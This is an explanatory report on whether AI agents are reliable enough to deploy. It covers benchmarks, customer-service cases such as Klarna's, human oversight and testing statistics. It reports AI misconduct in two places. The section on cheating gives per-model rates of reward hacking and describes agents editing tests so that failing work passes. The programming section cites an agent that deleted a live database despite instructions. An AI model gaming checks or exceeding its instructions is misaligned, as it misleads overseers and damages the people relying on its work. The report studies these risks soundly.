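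Agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which their accuracy rose a lot. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the web tasks. Agents coped well when tools failed but less well when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

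Part of this result depends on how the researchers defined consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. An agent's consistency would therefore fall if it improved from never completing a task to completing it nine times in ten. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to separate reliability from ability, but any firm would prefer an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time to one that always fails.

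The finding that agents can't detect their own failures is harder to dismiss. On the web tasks, the agents' confidence did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it got worse. A firm needs confidence to separate the two if it wants an agent to handle the easy cases and refer the rest to a person.

The study also used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The airline results come from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have since released better ones. The study is good evidence that, up to the middle of 2026, being capable did not automatically make agents reliable, but it is weaker evidence about the models firms are buying now.

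### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours (Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*) and an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

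Few firms would let an agent that fails one time in five work unsupervised, so they would like to see a time horizon for a 99 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there isn't one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in the same way, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown alike. Marcus objects that nobody knows, because nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. Both can be right, and even if the 99 per cent horizon is doubling as fast as the others, it may still be very short.

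A 50 per cent success rate can combine tasks that an AI agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is encouraging for a firm with repetitive work, because it can run each of its own tasks several times to find out which ones the agent consistently completes.

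AI time horizons are less precise than the charts suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

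The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that none involve interacting with other autonomous agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in very few of them. METR acknowledges most of this and compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

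Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on internal tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolations from benchmarks would predict several hours. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap must come from how human time is measured, since an expert may finish in 10 minutes what takes a newcomer an hour or more. That could account for a factor of ten, but Naam puts the gap at 33 to 41 times.

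Other tests on real work give similar results. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tests agents on the kinds of jobs people post on freelancing sites. The best agents now produce work a client would accept on about a fifth of these jobs, a rapid rise from 2.5 per cent a year earlier (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

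METR has begun to include more work that calls for judgment in its tests of AI models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design a new test of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a program marks the answers, but they have no program that can mark the design of a test or a reply to an angry customer.

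### Guessing and cheating

An agent that reports its failure does much less damage than one that presents a wrong result as correct. Two kinds of test measure how often models do the latter.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

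This rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. With a rate of 60 per cent, it answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16. A second model gets 50 right, but with a rate of 4 per cent it answers 2 wrongly and declines 48. Although the first model answers more questions correctly, the second is far safer to leave unsupervised if someone is available to take the 48 questions it declines. An agent that can look facts up will need to guess less often than a model answering from memory.

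Cheating is a separate problem. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing a check, and a model can learn to pass it without doing the task, for example by finding a hidden answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of reward hacking on 1 December. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

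Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating can produce many incidents, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. A firm running 1,000 agents, each with ten such opportunities a day, would see about 80 cheats a day at a rate of 0.8 per cent and about 410 at 4.1 per cent. Real rates could be higher or lower, depending on how closely the 25 scenarios resemble the firm's work.

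On another test, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating, the lowest of the models IT Brew lists, while Grok had 78 per cent and Gemini 75. Anthropic's model cheated far less than Grok in both tests, but the two rates for Opus 5.5 differ by a factor of nearly three. A firm can use such figures to rule out the worst models, but not to predict how often an agent will cheat in its own accounts department.

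Cheating also undermines the earlier exception for tasks that software can check. If an agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test, the firm will record a success, so the check has to be one the agent can't see or change.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Two well-known companies announced that AI had taken over customer service work and later went part of the way back.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant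 to improve profit by $40 million that year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, which lowered quality.

That admission is the main evidence that service got worse. Klarna's favourable figures are its own, and no outsider has published data on how often the assistant gave wrong answers or how many customers gave up. Faster resolution could mean that customers got better answers or that some stopped trying, though the fall in repeat enquiries is some evidence against the second explanation. The figure of 700 was an estimate of the workload, so the common story that Klarna sacked 700 people and had to hire them back is wrong. Klarna kept the assistant, which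 it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal and said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and kept the jobs, saying its assessment had not adequately accounted for all the relevant business considerations.

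The bank admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, but it did not say the bot gave bad answers, and it published no error rate. Calls might have risen because the bot failed to solve people's problems or for an unrelated reason. The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week also seems to be weak support for the cuts. If the 45 jobs were full-time, that is about nine calls per person per working day, which is very few unless the calls were unusually long.

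Both companies could easily count the work the AI had taken over, but it was harder to measure whether customers had got what they needed, and neither company published enough for outsiders to judge. The Commonwealth Bank's decision was premature in the sense used here if the bank relied on the call figures alone. There is too little evidence to say the same of Klarna's launch.

### Why firms deploy agents early

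An AI agent saves a firm money immediately, while the cost of its errors comes later, and much of it falls on other people. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 requests a month, each costing $6 with staff or $1 with an agent. The agent saves $500,000 a month. It also mishandles 5,000 more requests than staff would, and each of these costs the firm $40 in refunds and repeat calls and the customer $120 in money and time.

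The firm gains $300,000 a month, but its customers lose $600,000, so together they are $300,000 a month worse off. If the firm's own error costs take six months to appear, it will record $3 million in savings and almost no error costs in the first half-year, so a manager with an annual target has little reason to delay deployment.

Customers could in principle recover their losses, as one Air Canada passenger did. In 2022 a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay it. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay about C$800. The ruling makes the company liable, but few people will spend more than a year pursuing that amount, so most such errors will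 cost the company nothing.

Competition also pushes firms to automate early. Customers can compare two firms' prices but can't see how often each firm's agent makes mistakes. If one firm automates and cuts its prices, a rival that waits for better evidence loses business and gets little credit for the errors it avoided. Investors also see announcements about savings. Klarna went public in September 2025, so it had a reason to publicise its assistant, though nobody has shown that the listing influenced how it ran customer service.

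Demonstrations make agents look more reliable than they are. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of five tasks, it will complete all five about a third of the time. A vendor who records three attempts therefore has a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect video. The vendor also chooses the tasks, so the buyer sees something close to pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts) on easy cases. In deployment, the agent gets a single attempt at whatever customers ask.

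Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, blame premature automation on habits of thought as well as money. They argue that computer science is biased towards replacing people and puts too little effort into systems that work with them. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration between people and AI after disappointing results from full automation.

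Surveys suggest that haste is common. In September 2026 the consultancy Ernst & Young reported that 47 per cent of American AI leaders said their organisation had bypassed its AI governance process for urgent deployments. ABBYY, a software company, found that six in ten US companies thought they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* reports both figures without saying how many people each company surveyed or how it chose them. Both companies also sell products or advice to firms that are adopting AI. The figures also don't show whether firms tested their systems properly, because a firm could bypass its governance process and still test well, or follow every step and approve a system on a vendor's word.

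The better evidence comes from cases where an outsider could demand an explanation. The Commonwealth Bank had to defend its figures in a tribunal dispute, and auditors made HMRC account for launching a process it had not piloted. Such cases show in detail how an organisation went wrong, but not how often this happens, because firms whose agents work well or whose failures nobody notices seldom have to explain themselves.

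### The argument for starting early

Many people in business would answer that organisations learn by deploying agents before they are fully reliable. No test predicts everything customers will ask, or how they will behave when they know they are talking to a machine. Even a silent trial can't show whether people will explain a problem to a voice bot or keep shouting "agent" until they are transferred to a person. A firm that starts now finds out which requests go wrong, and its staff learn how to work with the system. Agents are also improving so fast that by the time a firm has proof that one model is reliable, that model will be obsolete.

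Most mistakes are also easy to reverse. A firm can correct a wrong refund the next day, and the Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs within about a month. The threshold rule implies that an agent can act on weaker evidence when a wrong action does little lasting harm.

The case for deploying agents early is strongest in programming. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Programmers can also restore an earlier version. But this supports early use with review. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Even in programming, agents working without review have made errors that were hard to reverse. They cite the coding company Replit, whose agent deleted a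 live database in 2025 despite instructions not to.

The claim that mistakes are cheap to reverse also depends on somebody noticing them. Customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but probably not about one that is too large. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, the customer may leave without complaining, and the firm will have only a record of a short conversation and a closed case.

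For the same reason, early use teaches a firm less than its supporters expect. A firm that relies only on complaints learns about the errors that customers notice and bother to report. To find the others, it could have staff re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen closed cases each month and phone some of the customers. In the example above, checking 500 cases a month at $20 each would cost $10,000, or 2 per cent of the savings. A firm that does this from the first day, and gives the agent more authority only as the results come in, can reasonably claim to be learning from early use.

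## Can a human supervisor make up for an unreliable system?

An organisation that can't show its system is reliable often promises that a person will check the output. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Checking works only if reviewers can tell the system's mistakes from its correct answers. They need information that doesn't come from the system, enough time, the skill to do the task themselves, the authority to overrule the system, and some reason to suspect that it is wrong.

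Reviewers who have all of these can make up for a lot of unreliability. In experiments, though, people often miss a machine's errors while feeling confident, and they also reject some of its correct answers.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 40 per cent of the errors, and wrongly overrules 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions. The reviewer removes 20 errors and adds about 28, leaving about 58, compared with 50 without a reviewer.

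In general, if e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrules, the error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

and review reduces the number of errors only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

When the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 19. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 3 per cent of correct decisions therefore has to catch more than 57 per cent of the errors to be any help. The same reviewer has very different effects on different systems:

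| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |

A reviewer helps most when the system is bad, but the bad system still makes 144 errors with a reviewer, nearly three times as many as the middle system makes without one.

The table counts all errors as equally harmful. In the middle row, review is still worthwhile if the errors it removes are more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those it adds. A benefits agency could arrange this by letting reviewers reverse a decision to stop a payment but not stop one themselves. Their mistakes would then let some fraudulent claims through without cutting off any honest families.

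A catch rate of 40 per cent is realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had an error that automatic checks exposed, and in the rest it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39 per cent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. They also had far more reason for suspicion than most reviewers have, because two-thirds of their tasks contained errors.

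### Why people miss a machine's errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when the machines controlled factories and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but leave the operators to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators must also check that the machine is working. But the machine is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

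Watching for rare faults is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash had this kind of job. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that operators need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

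People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they are actively looking for them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on visual search, in which people overlook more targets when a tenth or fewer of the images contain one. Other researchers have found this effect in simulated airport screening and in real breast cancer screening. The effect adds to the problem shown by the arithmetic above, because as a system improves, the reviewer needs a higher catch rate to be useful but will probably achieve a lower one.

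People's suspicion of a system may fade quickly after it fails. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

More time helps supervisors, though it's hard to say how much. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In about 7 per cent of assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether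 the figure was above 25 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they occurred.

People are also less likely to fix an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so takes extra effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An office that requires staff to justify in writing every decision to overrule the AI, but not decisions to agree with it, should expect fewer corrections.

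A clearer display doesn't necessarily make a supervisor more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

Authority to overrule the machine is the easiest of the five requirements to write into a policy. Participants in these experiments could change the machine's answer whenever they liked, and that clearly wasn't enough. Such authority may help even less in practice if an organisation teaches people to trust the system, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews.

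### Do expertise and training help?

Expertise in the task helps a good deal. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each, but a study of radiologists also suggests that expertise helps.

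*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly, so even they got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

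People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

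Wrong AI predictions can lead clinicians to make worse decisions than they would make alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using details from real cases. For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time on their own and 50 per cent after seeing its wrong predictions.

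Military training may be more effective. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

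In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8 and 18 per cent after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description had almost no effect on how often the public changed theirs.

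Training may not explain these encouraging results. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about what they would get by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI improved rapidly.

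Some automation bias in experiments may occur because participants don't care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used online workers judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of online workers therefore probably overstate how often professionals defer to a machine. Indifference doesn't fit as an explanation for the clinicians in the American experiment, who routinely treat such patients, although they too were answering a survey.

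Expertise in the task may be the best protection, but automation can gradually destroy it. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may therefore perform like a beginner when the machine fails and the job is unusually hard. The first people to supervise a system have usually done the work by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have those skills. A radiology department that lets software do the routine reading could have very few radiologists in 20 years of the kind who did best in the mammogram study.

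Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Both cost money even when nothing is going wrong. The most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer who distrusts the machine too much will override it when it is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

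The West Point cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected it in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers' count for the public is 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who were already right and kept their answer did not reject the advice.

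A 2024 trial with 50 American physicians is clearer evidence of wasted advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Sometimes the person should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely.

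Both kinds of mistake affect how well people and machines perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the combinations.

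The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

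Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in October covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their first analysis. They again found, in *AutoAnalysis*, that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The second figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. But these problems probably don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared in the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

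A supervisor can make up for an unreliable system, most plausibly when the supervisor is better at the task than the system. An organisation that keeps such people and gives them time to think about each case saves much less money than one that has a few junior staff approve a long queue of cases.

### Do oversight rules protect people?

Green (2021), a researcher on technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would struggle to defend by promising that an official will approve each decision. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame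 the official. HMRC's Child Benefit check fits Green's argument fairly well, since staff made every suspension and most were wrong.

Defenders of oversight can reply that well-designed review works. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI. When they used AMIE and could correct its responses, they caught most of the fabrications, and the combination produced fewer errors overall.

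*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, averaged from the ratings of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The rating would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

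Green's proposal can accommodate these results. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and give empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case. An agency could offer a trial like the one in cardiology as evidence, but it would have no reason to run one under a policy that merely requires a person to be involved.

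### When review works

Review is more useful when the system uses the abstention rules described earlier to refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the system with 50 errors refers its 100 least certain cases, which contain 30 of those errors. The same reviewer catches 12 of the 30 and wrongly overrules two of the other 70 cases, so 40 errors remain instead of 58. With fewer cases to review, the reviewer can also spend ten times as long on each. If the extra time raises the share of errors caught to 70 per cent, about 31 errors remain.

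The other 20 errors are in cases nobody reviews, so the system has to be good at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues mention two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Referral can also change how people decide. In a third setup, Jabbour and colleagues withheld all the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and told clinicians that the AI was deferring to them. The clinicians' accuracy was 55 per cent, better than the 50 per cent with wrong advice but perhaps still below the 62 per cent without AI. They failed to give 42 per cent of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31 per cent without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction about a condition to mean that the patient didn't have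 it.

An organisation also can't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on referred cases as on ordinary ones, because the mix of cases may differ. Pesenti and colleagues set three referral methods to pass about 10 per cent of chest X-rays to a person, and the methods referred between 38 and 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung, which was rare in the data. In a separate experiment, 226 people classified 150 pictures of galaxies. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix, possibly because a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves.

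Reviewers also do better when they have evidence the machine lacks. A caseworker who sees only a claimant's file and a fraud score can do little except repeat the machine's inference, but one who phones the employer may learn that the wages stopped in March. HMRC's payroll check worked this way.

Soldiers often can't get evidence in time to check an AI system's decisions. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro imagines troops who have heard of a threat involving a white van and then see one. He argues that a person under fire, with no more information than the system, can't reliably correct its individual decisions. He proposes that people instead set the acceptable balance of errors in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. His argument seems right when the person knows nothing more than the system, but it is less convincing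 if a soldier has just heard by radio that the local clinic uses a white van. Watching for patterns of error also can't protect the people harmed before a pattern appears.

Finally, an organisation has to measure what its reviewers catch. It can add cases with known errors to the queue, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. With about 90 such cases, it could estimate a catch rate near 40 per cent to within 10 percentage points. It also needs to re-examine a sample of the decisions that reviewers overruled, because reviewers can achieve a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything.

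Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about the planted cases, and showing them afterwards which ones they missed, should reduce that problem. In the coding study, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so they would have been poor judges of their own improvement.

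## How can an organisation show that a system is ready?

An organisation has to run the system on enough realistic cases, and check the results carefully enough, to show that harmful errors are rarer than a limit it set beforehand. No single test is enough, because old records, live data and real decisions each expose different faults. Organisations therefore usually give the system authority in stages. How much testing each stage needs depends mostly on how rare the errors have to be.

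### The rule of three

Suppose a welfare agency wants to know how often its system would wrongly stop an honest payment. It tries the system on n honest claims and finds no wrongful stops. If the true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The agency can rule out any error rate that would make a clean run very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

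n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After 300 claims with no errors, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 clean claims. (The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean run would happen at most about one time in 20.)

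A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the agency would need about 47,000 claims in all to reach the same standard. It can't discard the failed test and repeat it until no errors appear. A system that makes one error in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 claims without a mistake, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

The rule also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 30,000 claims come from 300 people, with 100 monthly claims each. If the system gets either all or none of a person's claims right, the agency has only 300 independent trials and can rule out only error rates above 1 per cent. Similarly, 30,000 claims from one quiet month are very weak evidence of how the system would perform in a recession.

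A test can underestimate the error rate by even more when its cases don't resemble real use. If 2 per cent of real claims involve a kind of income that never appeared in the test, the system could get every one of them wrong. Its overall error rate could be just over 2 per cent, about 200 times the limit the agency thought it had established. For a missile shield of the kind Parnas criticised, there are no realistic trials to count.

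Updating the system partway through has a similar effect. If the vendor replaces the model after 20,000 clean claims, the next 10,000 are the only direct evidence about the new version. Rerunning the old cases on the new model is worthwhile, but the vendor may have tuned it on those cases.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every error. If checkers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the agency needs 75,000 claims with no detected errors instead of 30,000. Developers of driverless cars similarly need a very large number of test miles because fatal crashes are rare per mile.

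### Choosing a task and setting an error budget

An organisation can't run trials like these for every task it might automate, so it needs a way to shortlist tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) proposes comparing what a system can do with what the work demands. It uses the high jump as an analogy. A coach who knows that an athlete can reliably clear two metres can predict that the athlete will fail at three, but couldn't predict much from an 85 per cent success rate without knowing the heights attempted.

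They took about 19,500 questions from existing AI tests and had two language models rate how much each question demanded of abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. From the questions that each of six AI systems got right, they estimated its level on eight groups of abilities. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work chose their most important activities and divided 100 points among the five abilities that each activity needed most. A system's suitability for an activity is then

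S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₖ^wₖ

where each θ is the system's level on one ability and each w is that ability's share of the importance, with the shares adding up to 1. The systems differed more from one ability to another than from one model family to another, so the choice of task may matter more than the choice of supplier.

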